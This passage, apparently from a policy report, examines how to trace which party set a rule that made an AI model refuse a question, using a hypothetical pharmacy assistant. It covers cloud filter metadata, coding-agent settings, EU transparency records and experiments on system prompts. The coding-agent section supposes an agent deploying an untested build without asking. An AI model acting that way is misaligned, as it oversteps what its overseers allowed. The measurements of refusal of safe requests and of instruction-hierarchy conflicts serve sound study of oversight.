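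Only "managed customers" may apply for that approval, and Microsoft says it is not currently possible to become one. Most companies therefore cannot change the platform's block on high-severity text, but they can adjust the filtering of anything less severe.

With each response, Azure can return the category, the severity and whether the filter blocked the text, separately for the question and the answer. Microsoft lists no field for who set the threshold. But because the permitted settings are known, an investigator can work some of it out:

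| Severity and result | What it implies about the threshold |
|---|---|
| Low, blocked | The customer tightened it |
| Medium, blocked | Default or stricter; the result can't distinguish them |
| Medium, not blocked | The customer loosened it |
| High, blocked | Any setting with blocking switched on |
| High, not blocked | The customer had approval to switch blocking off |

If the result for the dose question was "self-harm, low, blocked", somebody at the pharmacy must have tightened the filter. If it was "medium, blocked", the pharmacy may never have changed the setting, and an investigator has to check its configuration.

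Finding the right configuration takes more care on Azure than on Bedrock, because on Azure a specific setting replaces a general one instead of adding to it. A guardrail named in a request overrides the model's guardrail, and an agent's guardrail overrides its model's. If head office set a strict threshold on the model, an engineer could replace it for a single call with one line in the request. The results don't include the guardrail's name, so the pharmacy should save the line that names it with each request. It should also save dated copies of its guardrails, since Microsoft's instructions describe editing them in place and don't mention numbered versions.

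### Three complaints about Azure's filters

Posts on Microsoft's public support forum show how this looks to customers. They are anecdotes from people who had a problem, so they don't show how often such problems occur. Nobody outside the companies can check the details.

Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, described a startup that had loosened its filters as far as it could, so that they blocked only high-risk text. The filter still blocked a prompt in which Bell could find nothing high-risk, and blocked it again after the company removed everything that might be misread. The company applied for modified guardrails, but Microsoft rejected the application, with "Unmanaged" as the reason. Going by the table above, Microsoft set the rule that blocked the prompt, because the company was already using the loosest permitted setting and only Microsoft's fixed limit remained. Bell couldn't find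 out why the text scored "high".

The severity scores a filter assigns may also change. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, Lee (2026) reported for LG Electronics in January that the filter had blocked requests for IT news and for news about Yemen as high-severity violence, but now let the same requests through as low. Lee said the company had changed nothing and asked whether a history of changes existed. A Microsoft moderator recommended a filter setting, which Lee accepted as a solution, but the public reply didn't explain the drop or provide a history. If Lee's account is right, an investigator could compare every version of LG's configuration and find no cause, because the change was in Microsoft's classifier.

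Customers can also blame the wrong filter. Rehman (2025), in *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, complained that Azure's default filter was blocking phone numbers that users typed. The moderator accepted this and explained how to adjust severity levels. But according to Microsoft's documentation, the personal-data filter is off by default and applies only to the model's answers. Something else may have removed the phone numbers. The saved results for one blocked message would have shown whether any filter acted.

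### Google's response codes

As of 2025, Google's Gemini API also combined adjustable and fixed filters. Customers could choose thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit text and dangerous content, but protections against certain harms, such as the endangerment of children, always stayed on. The thresholds apply to the estimated probability that text is harmful, so a question can be rated very likely to fall into a category without being severe.

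Each request includes the thresholds, so the saved request is a good record of what the deployer chose. Google's response codes also help with tracing, because one code means that an adjustable safety filter stopped the text and another marks prohibited content that the customer can't choose to allow. A pharmacy that saw the first code would know to check its own thresholds. Azure's results don't include such a direct signal, so the investigator has to reason from severities.

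### Managed settings in a coding agent

The pharmacy's engineers may themselves use an AI system that several parties configure. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that reads and edits files and runs commands on an engineer's computer. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives five levels, and the highest one that contains a setting normally decides it:

| Level, highest first | Who sets it |
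|---|---|
| Managed settings | The organisation |
| Command line | The engineer, for one session |
| Project local file | The engineer, for one project |
| Shared project file | The team |
| User file | The engineer, for all projects |

If several files list commands that the agent may run without asking, Claude Code merges the lists rather than ranking them, unless the organisation has restricted permissions to its own. A few security settings are also exceptions to the ranking, because Claude Code applies a stricter value even if it comes from a lower level.

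Suppose the agent deploys an untested version of the pharmacy's assistant without asking anyone. The permission could have come from any of several files, and the project local file is easy to overlook. Claude Code writes a permanent permission there when the agent asks to run a command and the engineer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". She may not think of that click as setting a rule. Claude Code also keeps the file out of version control, so there is no history of when the permission appeared. The organisation could have prevented the unapproved deployment with a managed rule that the agent must always ask before deploying, since a saved permission doesn't override such a rule.

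A status command lists the settings files that loaded, but Anthropic says it doesn't show which file supplied each setting. The opening screen does name the file that set the model, if it was a project or managed file. Doing the same for permissions would answer the pharmacy's question directly.

The rules also depend on where the agent runs. A session in the cloud doesn't read the engineer's personal files or the managed settings stored on her laptop, although it can receive managed settings that the organisation distributes through its Claude account. She could therefore get a permission prompt in one place and not the other.

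### What the deployer and the user can each see

The coding agent's user is an employee with access to her own machine, and she can see considerably more than the user of the pharmacy's assistant, who is a customer.

| Matter | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that blocked a question on Bedrock | Identifier, version, level and owning account, if returned | Only what the app displays |
| Who changed that guardrail | A role and sometimes a person, though possibly only in head office's log | Nothing |
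| Filter result on Azure | Category, severity and whether it blocked | Only what the app displays |
| Why Azure gave that severity | Nothing | Nothing |
| Filter result on Google | A code that separates adjustable from prohibited content | Only what the app displays |
| Settings behind a coding agent's action | Managed settings and shared project files | The files that loaded, but not which one supplied each setting |

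For the customer-facing systems, the deployer decides most of what appears in the last column. The owner of a Bedrock guardrail writes its message for blocked questions. Head office could write, "Our head office doesn't allow this assistant to discuss doses. Please ask a pharmacist." If the app displayed that text unchanged, the customer would learn who set the rule without seeing a log. She couldn't check the statement, because the version number and the CloudTrail entry would stay with the pharmacy.

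## Content-moderation records: what public reporting of decisions reveals and how reliable it is

The pharmacy decides how much its customer learns about a refusal. If a social media company had removed her post instead, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, would have entitled her to an explanation. The DSA covers online services that carry other people's content, and companies have since filed billions of public records of individual decisions under it. These records are good evidence of what companies write when they have to explain each restriction.

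The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes three kinds of record that the law requires. A company that hosts users' content must send a statement of reasons to anyone whose content it removes or restricts. Online platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission runs and anyone can download. Companies must also publish transparency reports with totals at least once a year, or twice a year for services with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU.

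A chat assistant that refuses to answer hasn't restricted anything the customer posted, so the pharmacy probably doesn't have to give her any of this. But its managers could copy the format, and social media companies' experience shows which parts work.

### What a statement of reasons contains

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) lists the minimum a company must tell a user about a moderation decision. The company must say what it restricted, for how long and in which countries. It must give the facts behind the decision, including whether somebody reported the content, and disclose any use of automation. It must cite the law or contract term it relied on and explain why that applied. It must also tell the user how to contest the decision, through its own complaints system or an outside dispute body.

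The Commission turned most of this into database fields. Four of the compulsory ones bear directly on tracing a rule, and the European Commission's *API and Schema* gives their permitted values:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Ground for the decision | Illegal content; content incompatible with the company's terms |
| Source | Notice under the DSA; notice from a trusted flagger; other notification; the company's own initiative |
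| Automated detection | Yes; no |
| Automated decision | Fully; partially; not automated |

(A trusted flagger is an organisation that a national regulator has recognised as expert in illegal content, and whose notices get priority.)

Kaushal and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the database had no field for routes of appeal, and the current list of fields still lacks one. The user's own copy must include this information, so the gap mostly affects researchers, who can't see whether a company later reversed a particular decision.

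The "ground" field looks like the most useful for tracing because it distinguishes legal rules from the company's own. Kaushal and colleagues analysed 131 million statements that 16 large services filed over ten days in November 2023. The companies based 99.8 per cent of them on their own terms and 0.2 per cent on illegality.

Some of the rules that companies report as their own terms come from legislation, so the records do not show that the companies devised nearly all the rules. Among the statements that Amazon based on its terms, 4.7 per cent cited Germany's packaging law. German legislators wrote that rule, but the "ground" field attributes it to Amazon. LinkedIn and Pinterest state that when content breaks both the law and their terms, they report only the terms. An optional field lets a company add that the content was also illegal, but Snapchat is the only large social media platform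 that uses it systematically.

The statements rarely identify a specific rule either. In the same sample, companies left blank the field for a link to the relevant law or terms in 99.9 per cent of statements. Facebook cited "sections 3.2 of our terms of service" in every statement based on its terms, whatever the user had done. Google Shopping, which filed more than half of the sample, used one standard paragraph to describe the facts in 99.5 per cent of its statements. AliExpress was the exception, telling one seller, for example, that a product looked too much like a named brand's logo.

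The missing links matter because the Commission also runs a public database of services' terms. It covers more than 790 sets of terms from over 400 services, checks them several times a day and highlights changes. An outsider could use it to find the exact wording of a rule on the day a company applied it, if the company identified that rule in its statement of reasons.

### Two official accounts of the same decisions

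Companies describe their decisions in both the database and their transparency reports, so researchers can compare the two. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) does this for the eight largest social media platforms. It compares all 353.12 million statements from the database's first 100 days, which ended on 2 January 2024, with the reports covering the nearest period.

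The companies' reports and their database entries differed most on automation. TikTok reported that software removed 45 per cent of the non-advertising content it took down, but the figure in its database entries was 95 per cent. X reported using automation for 36.5 per cent of its actions on content and 74.3 per cent of its actions on accounts, but marked all its database entries as involving no automation. The periods covered only partly overlapped, which might explain a small difference but is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

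Facebook and Instagram reported removing millions of items automatically, yet never marked a database entry as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta, which owns both platforms, may count a decision as partly human because its staff check the software's accuracy. The researchers disagree with that reading because no person takes part in the individual decision. The same dispute would arise with AI guardrails if a pharmacist reviewed a sample of blocked questions every month but took no part in blocking a particular customer's question.

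Snapchat credited several hundred decisions to trusted flaggers before any regulator had appointed one. It had its own programme with the same name, so this was probably an honest mistake. But the incorrect entries were in a compulsory field, and they would have misled an investigator trying to find out which outsider had asked for those removals.

The European Commission tried to fix such problems with a common template for the reports. Since 1 July 2025 companies have had to collect their figures in the same machine-readable format, and the first harmonised reports came out in February 2026. According to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the template and the database now use the same categories, so anyone can check the reports against the database at scale.

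In May 2026, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, published the results of such a check. They compared the same eight platforms' 630.27 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the harmonised reports for the same six months. The counts should have been nearly identical:

| Platform | Own-initiative actions under its terms: database | Same, in reports | Actions after ordinary DSA notices: database | Same, in reports |
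|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87m | 171.81m | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 53.09m | 55.92m | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15m | 4.01m | 24,570 | 484 |
| Pinterest | 168.57m | 184.34m | 335 | 1,362 |
| Snapchat | 0.69m | 19.79m | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| TikTok | 169.18m | 258.69m | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| X | None | 20.87m | None | 388,095 |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17m | 29.95m | 210,933 | 418,761 |

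Facebook's and Instagram's figures in the database are close to those in their own reports, but Snapchat's are hard to reconcile. In the database, about 72 per cent of Snapchat's decisions began with a notice from outside the company, but in its report almost none did, possibly because its two reporting systems classify ordinary user complaints differently. Whatever the cause, nobody can use these records to tell how often an outsider prompted Snapchat to act.

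On a scale from 1 to 5, the researchers gave X's database entries 1.00, the lowest score of any platform, and its report 4.67, which was near the highest. They suspect that separate teams at X prepare the two, and they suggest that the platforms in general produce the two kinds of record through partly independent internal processes. If so, the pharmacy should produce its statements and its totals from the same log.

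Platforms can also be late in submitting records to the database. X submitted half of its statements 31 days or more after the decision, and TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, although the law requires submission "without undue delay". A user who looked for her case in the week she complained might well find no record of it.

Snap, Snapchat's owner, handled the revision of its report well. It replaced the report with a second version, *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), on 1 April and kept the February original available, so anyone who quotes its figures can say which version they come from.

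Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* says the template's section on appeals also requires companies to report how many complaints they received and whether they upheld or reversed the original decisions. Of the eight platforms, only Pinterest reported partial reversals, in 0.5 per cent of cases. A total count of reversals can't show whether staff misapplied a good rule or correctly applied a bad one. For that, companies would have to count reversals separately for each rule. If the pharmacy reversed half the refusals under head office's dosing guardrail and hardly any under the platform's self-harm filter, it would know to rewrite the dosing guardrail.

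Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* that companies write both records, so comparing them shows only whether a company is consistent. They propose a second check against the company's internal data. Regulators and approved researchers can request such data under Article 40 of the DSA, rebuild the statement that the company should have filed, and compare it with the one it filed. Facebook's close match in the table shows that Meta's two reporting systems agree, but an outsider would need this second check to learn whether either is accurate. Researchers who have tried to use Article 40 complain of narrow eligibility rules and slow, vague replies.

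### When a government asked for the restriction

A company sometimes restricts content because an official wanted it to. The harmonised reports count formal orders from national authorities, but the database has no separate value for them. A company would have to file an order under something like "other notification", and naming the source is optional. An official without an order can also report a post like anyone else. If the company then removes the post under its own terms, the record may not show that an official was involved.

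The Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary standard that civil-society groups and academics published in 2018 and expanded in 2021, ask companies to tell a user when a state body flagged her content or ordered its removal, and to name that body unless the law forbids it. They also ask companies to publish the number of such requests and say whether each relied on the law or on the company's own rules. This last detail is useful for tracing because it distinguishes the party that wrote a rule from the party that asked the company to apply it.

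Compliance has been uneven. Urman and Makhortykh compared large platforms' reports with the principles in 2023. According to a summary by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, they found that Snapchat complied fully and Google did especially well on state involvement, but many companies fell short on how they handle reports of bad content. Tessa and colleagues report that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has found that transparency reports often understate contacts with law enforcement.

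The figures that AI developers publish on government requests mostly concern user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for account information without content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. All of these requests sought data about users, so the figures don't show whether any government wanted ChatGPT to refuse a topic. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* does cover orders to act against illegal content, and reports that the company received none from EU member states that year.

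An informal request would also be missing from that count. Suppose an official at the medicines regulator phones the pharmacy's chief pharmacist and suggests that chat assistants shouldn't discuss painkiller doses. Head office extends its guardrail the next day. Because there was no order, every later refusal looks like the pharmacy's own idea. Only a note in the change record, or a disclosure of the kind the Santa Clara Principles ask for, would reveal the phone call.

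### A statement of reasons for the refused dose question

Suppose head office's guardrail blocked the sixteen-year-old's question, and the pharmacy wanted to explain the refusal in the database's format. It might file this:

```
platform_name                     the pharmacy chain
puid                              refusal-88213
decision_visibility               other: "answer withheld"
decision_ground                   incompatible with terms
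incompatible_content_ground       "Assistant terms, section 4"
incompatible_content_explanation  "We do not give dosing advice."
decision_facts                    "A filter matched the question
                                   to a restricted topic."
category                          other violation of terms
content_type                      text
content_date                      2026-11-18
application_date                  2026-11-18
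territorial_scope                 IE
source_type                       own voluntary initiative
automated_detection               yes
automated_decision                fully
```

It would help the customer to learn from the form that software made the decision because of the topic, and that no human read her question. But the form fits this case badly because it allows only two grounds, both of which imply that the user did something wrong. Asking for a number printed on the packet breaks no rule that a customer could be expected to know.

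The larger problem is that the pharmacy could file almost exactly the same statement if the cloud platform's self-harm filter had blocked the question instead. "Own voluntary initiative" would still be the nearest value, even though the cloud company took the initiative. The same would be true if the app team's line in the system prompt or the parent's account setting had blocked it.

| What an investigator needs | Nearest field | Does it work for the dose question? |
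|---|---|---|
| Whether software decided | Automated decision | Yes |
| Which rule applied | Contractual ground, as free text | Only if the company is specific |
| Which version of the rule | None; the decision has a date but no time | No |
| Who set the rule | None; only the company that filed is named | No |
| Who approved it | None | No |
| Whether another rule also matched | None | No |
| Who asked for the restriction | Source, and optional identity | Only for a complaint about this one question |
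| How to contest the decision | None in the public copy | Yes, in the customer's copy |

A social media company usually writes the rules it applies, so a record that names the company also identifies the rule's author. The database's designers therefore had little reason to ask for the author separately. When four parties can each set rules for one conversation, the name of the company that filed the record does little to identify who set the rule.

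Three more fields would fix much of this: the party that set the rule, the rule's version, and the party whose software applied it. On some cloud platforms, the pharmacy could fill them in automatically from the data returned with a blocked request. The first field would also need to allow "unknown" for refusals by the model itself, because companies required to give an answer they don't have would write more paragraphs like Google Shopping's.

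### What AI developers publish about their own enforcement

OpenAI's DSA report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, the Sora 1 video generator, a developer forum, and GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that other people build with their own instructions. The report uses the common template, but readers need the cover letter to interpret the numbers. OpenAI counts a warning to a user as a suspension of service, so the suspension total includes people who never lost access. If it removes an item and closes the account, it counts two actions. In the letter, OpenAI doesn't mention refusals by the model or explain how the figures account for restrictions that a GPT's builder wrote.

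Counts of notices also depend on what a company does with the notices it gets. In September 2025, researchers at the campaign group CCDH posed as a 13-year-old in Dublin, had two conversations with ChatGPT and reported harmful replies through OpenAI's form for European users. CCDH published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and the researchers wanted to make a point, but it is one of the few outside checks on such a reporting system.

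Unlike the public database, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) separates the company's own detection systems from the blocking of web links, which an outside search provider carries out "at our direction". Readers can therefore tell which party acted and which gave the instruction, though only for a whole category of enforcement and not for single decisions. The report still shows that a company can publish this information without revealing anything sensitive.

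Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans. Its *Platform Security* (2025) gives a total of 1.1 million for the second half of 2024, and the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025. The July edition gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Anthropic can base a ban on its usage policy, its terms of service or its list of supported countries. A single total can't show whether more people broke the rules, detection improved or Anthropic changed a rule.

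Users appealed 36,000 of the earliest set of bans, and Anthropic overturned 1,500, or about 4 per cent of the appeals. According to the campaign site No AI Lockout, Anthropic reported 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025, or about 3 per cent. These low rates could mean that nearly all the bans were correct or that the reviewers rarely changed their minds. The figures don't include the pharmacy's customer because she has no account with the developer, so it can't ban her and she can't appeal.

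Companies have begun to tell users more about individual refusals, at least under pressure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported in June that Anthropic would inform people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. The user then learns the reason, which is much of the purpose of a statement of reasons. She still can't tell from this whether the company or a government decided that the topic was a concern.

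European reporting will soon expand. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. These include yearly audits and access to data for researchers. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision rests on the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unsettled how far the duties apply to ordinary chat, where a question about painkillers would usually come up.

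### The case against reporting every refusal

Volume is an obvious objection to such reporting, mainly because it makes the statements repetitive. Maynard, who built a tool for exploring the database, puts it at about four terabytes, with a couple of billion new statements a month. Storage is evidently manageable, and the Commission publishes monthly summaries small enough for a laptop. But a company that files millions of statements a day uses software to write them, and the software produces the same text repeatedly. If every chat assistant in Europe also filed its refusals, the likely result would be billions more rows labelled "restricted topic".

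Refusals are also harder to count than removals, because a post is either removed or left up, while an assistant can answer half a question, add a warning, or change the subject. The pharmacy could count the questions its guardrail blocked, but to count the ones the model avoided, someone would first have to define avoidance. Two companies would probably define it differently, as the disputes over "fully automated" suggest.

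Privacy is a stronger objection for AI than for social media, because people tell a chat assistant things they would never post. A record that someone in a small town asked one pharmacy about overdose limits on a certain evening may identify that person even without a name. The DSA requires companies to keep personal data out of the public copy, and they respond by making that copy vague. The private copy would also be a problem in the pharmacy example, because the parent manages the account and a detailed statement sent to the account holder would reveal what the teenager had asked.

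The strongest objection is that companies report their own decisions. Regulators have had a database, a template and legal powers over the social media companies, yet in late 2025 Snapchat's two records still differed by a factor of almost 600 on how many decisions began with a notice. Nothing suggests that thousands of smaller deployers would report more reliably. A public register of AI refusals could easily seem open even though readers would learn little from it about who restricted what.

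These objections apply to publishing an entry for every refusal, but much less to giving each refused customer a reason. The reason can be a single sentence in the chat, where nobody else sees it. The pharmacy could keep the full record for as long as a complaint is possible, and publish monthly totals for each rule with the name of the party that set it. An auditor could then check a few hundred randomly chosen refusals against the logs, which would test the pharmacy's honesty better than a large number of unread public statements.

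## Experiments: whether the recorded rule explains what the model did

When the model itself refuses the dose question, an ordinary log can't show whether the system prompt or another rule acting inside the model caused the refusal. An auditor will find the line "Do not give dosing advice" in the saved system prompt, followed a second later by a reply that declines to state a dose, and may naturally assume that the line caused the refusal.

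Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, distinguishes which source is entitled to direct a model from which change in the text alters the reply. An entitled party's instruction may have no effect, and text from a party with no authority may have a large one. Rulebooks and change records help determine who is entitled to direct the model, but finding out what altered the reply takes experiments.

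### What researchers claim system prompts can do

In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues reviewed what researchers say system prompts achieve. They started with 923 records from 2022 to 2025 in Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 287 after removing duplicates and papers that made no distinct claim. They sorted the claims by goal and marked each as a claim that prompts help or hinder that goal.

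The result was eight kinds of goal. Six are about the AI system: alignment with people's values, accessibility, adaptability, performance, stability and security. The other two are about how to write and maintain the prompts, and whether anyone can audit them.

The papers disagree about how stable a model's behaviour is. Some report that layered instructions with explicit priorities keep it consistent, even over long conversations. Others report that models resolve conflicts with only moderate accuracy, drift over several turns, or answer differently when the instructions are reordered. To make systems easier to audit, some papers propose standard evaluations, and documentation that links a prompt to the decisions made under it. But other papers find that a prompt's effects vary with the model, the subject and small changes in phrasing, so one evaluation may not cover many products.

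Both sides may be right, since they tested different models on different tasks. The review collects claims and doesn't pool measurements, so an investigator can't use it to estimate how often a given line works. It does give her good reason not to assume that a line that worked in someone else's product also works in the pharmacy's assistant. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt reads as if it follows a principle but doesn't reliably produce the behaviour.

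### The same words in a different place

*Position is Power* tested whether the placement of information in a prompt affects a model's output. It covered six commercial models from 2024 and 50 labels for people, such as "a Christian" or "a union leader". Each model received the user's identity in either the system prompt or the user's own message, then described each of the 50 groups. A classifier scored how negative each description was.

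For every group, the researchers measured the gap between the audience that drew the most negative description and the one that drew the least, and averaged the gaps. This table shows how much larger the average gap was when the identity sat in the system prompt:

| Model | Difference |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
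| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.003 |

When the prompt only hinted at the identity, the difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 0.166. The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as an organ transplant. For all six models except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the ones the model gave with no identity.

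The study did not isolate the effect of placement, which matters for tracing. The system prompt named the identity and also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the identity. The measured difference therefore combines the effects of placement and the extra instruction, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

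In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the text of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model. They gave 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) up to five instructions that no single reply could satisfy together, and used software to determine which instruction each of the 1.9 million replies followed.

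The order of conflicting lines strongly affected which one the models followed. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either, compared with only 23 to 63 per cent when the lines were in separate messages. The deployer's line came first, in the system message. Qwen 3 models followed it in 6 to 17 per cent of its conflicts with later lines, and the newer Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12 to 42 per cent. For OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the figures were 63 and 76 per cent. OpenAI trained these models to rank the deployer's messages above the user's, which probably explains much of the gap, though the families also differ in other ways.

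When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the deployer's policy did worse in the real system message than in a labelled user message with the same words. The gap appeared in every model and ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The models' chat formats place tool descriptions next to the system message, so the message role may not be the cause. Still, a company that moves a safety rule into the system prompt to strengthen it could weaken it instead.

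Based on a keyword search, at most 2.9 per cent of the replies in which the model chose between two instructions mentioned or hinted at a conflict. The pharmacy's customer therefore can't expect the assistant to say that it ignored another instruction.

Most instructions in these tests were single invented lines, and the largest model had 122 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the biggest commercial models.

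### Current scores on conflicting instructions

In 2024, researchers proposed training models to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above text returned by tools. The table gives scores from three benchmarks published in 2026 that measure how well such training works: *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin), *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues) and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues).

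| Test | Model | Higher-ranked instruction won |
|---|---|---|
| McCauley and colleagues: system against user | Average of 32 configurations | 84.6% |
| Same | GPT 5.4 | 98.3% |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% |
| Same | Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% |
| Guo and colleagues: developer message against user | GPT-5-Mini, before and after extra training | 83%, 95% |
| Same: system against developer message | Same | 86%, 86% |
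| Zhang and colleagues: up to 12 ranked levels | Leading models, including GPT-5.4 | About 40% of tasks passed |

Guo and colleagues use OpenAI's terms, in which the pharmacy would write the developer message and OpenAI the system message. The extra training made the model much better at following the pharmacy's instructions over the customer's, but no better at handling conflicts between OpenAI and the pharmacy. The customer cannot see these conflicts, and often the pharmacy cannot either.

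The 40 per cent understates how often models follow individual instructions, because Zhang and colleagues pass a reply only if it follows every winning instruction, and their coding tasks have six on average. A model that followed each of six instructions 86 per cent of the time, independently, would pass about 40 per cent of tasks (0.86⁶ ≈ 0.40). But changing only the way the prompt marked the ranks lowered the performance of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8 per cent. This suggests that a company with many layers of rules shouldn't rely on numbered priorities alone.

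Compliance also depends on the kind of rule. McCauley and colleagues, who work at a security vendor, found that models kept to restrictions on topic and stance in 93.8 per cent of conflicts but obeyed a ban on all tool calls in only 53.2 per cent. In matched tests, telling the model in the system prompt to ignore attempts to override the rule raised compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent. A dosing restriction is a rule about topic, so a good model will probably follow it.

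Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the restriction caused the refusal, because the benchmark passes any reply that follows the rule, including one from a model that would have avoided the topic anyway. The control tests don't settle this because they keep the system's rule and change the user's request. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) comes closer to a causal test, since it compares replies with and without the conflicting lower-ranked instruction. The pharmacy needs to compare replies with and without its own rule.

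### How far a system prompt shifts refusals

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) kept users' requests fixed and varied only the system prompt. They tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, including ones that favour answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Each kind had a vague, an explicit and an even more detailed version. They collected 2.4 million usable replies.

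A prompt can raise refusals by helping the model recognise unsafe requests or by making it readier to refuse anything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated these effects with signal detection theory. If H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means that the model is readier to refuse.

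The prompts mostly changed c. It averaged 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. Making the prompts more detailed lowered c from 0.506 to 0.363 but left d′ at about 2.4. For a model with that d′, switching from the answering prompts to the refusing ones would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74 to 82 per cent and refusals of safe requests from about 4 to 7 per cent. The customer's question about a painkiller is a safe request, so the refusing prompts would make the model more likely to refuse it.

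Prompts that favoured refusing raised the refusal rate to 20.8 per cent, from 15.5 per cent under the other kinds of prompt. Roughly three quarters of the refusals under those prompts would therefore be expected under the others too, and an investigator who blamed the prompt for every refusal would be wrong about most of them. A specific line against dosing advice would probably affect dosing questions more than these general prompts affected a mixed set of requests.

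The refusal analysis tested the newest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each, so there is less evidence for them than for the other models. An older and smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies, and the final labels matched a human rater's on 72 of 105 replies. Most of the mismatches were on replies that gave some safe help instead of refusing outright.

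### The removal test

The pharmacy can apply the same idea to a single complaint. It reruns the customer's conversation many times with every rule in place, then many times with one party's rule taken out, and compares the refusal rates. All the figures in this example are invented:

| Version | Runs | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules in place | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| App team's dosing line removed | 200 | 62 | 31% |

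The difference is 61 percentage points. Because the model's replies vary by chance, another 400 runs would give a slightly different figure. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 200 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 200) ≈ 0.038

and a 95 per cent interval extends about twice that far on either side, from roughly 54 to 68 points. The line clearly matters.

The line still doesn't account for every refusal. If the line never makes the model answer a question it would otherwise have refused, about two thirds of the refusals (61 of 92) depended on the line, and the rest would have happened without it. The test can't show which group the refusal the customer received belongs to, but the pharmacy can truthfully tell her that the line was probably responsible, with odds of about two to one.

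Detecting small effects takes many more runs. Suppose that removing the parent's sentence instead lowers the rate from 92 to 89 per cent. With 200 runs of each version, the interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +9 points, so the sentence might have no effect or a moderate one. The pharmacy would need about 1,500 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

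The arithmetic assumes a fair comparison, so a neutral sentence of similar length should replace the deleted line. Otherwise the later lines move up, and Laddha and colleagues' results suggest that order alone can change the outcome. The test should also use the product's own randomness setting. *Position is Power* set randomness to zero, which suits a comparison of many different prompts, but 200 runs of one question at that setting would yield almost the same reply every time.

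Testing several wordings of the question makes the result more general, but ten replies to each of twenty wordings are not 200 independent observations. In a small pilot with 54 replies to 18 test items, Reynolds found that most of his intervals became too wide to be informative once he treated the items as the independent units.

The pharmacy should also write down what counts as a refusal before it sees the results. Gupta and Tanwisuth's software and human rater might well have classified a reply like "I can't advise you, but the packet states the maximum" differently.

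### When two rules each suffice

Removing one rule at a time can miss the cause altogether. Suppose the parent's sentence is stricter and tells the model not to discuss medicines at all. The pharmacy now tests all four combinations, again with invented results:

| Dosing line | Parent's sentence | Refusals in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| In | In | 194 (97%) |
| Out | In | 188 (94%) |
| In | Out | 190 (95%) |
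| Out | Out | 12 (6%) |

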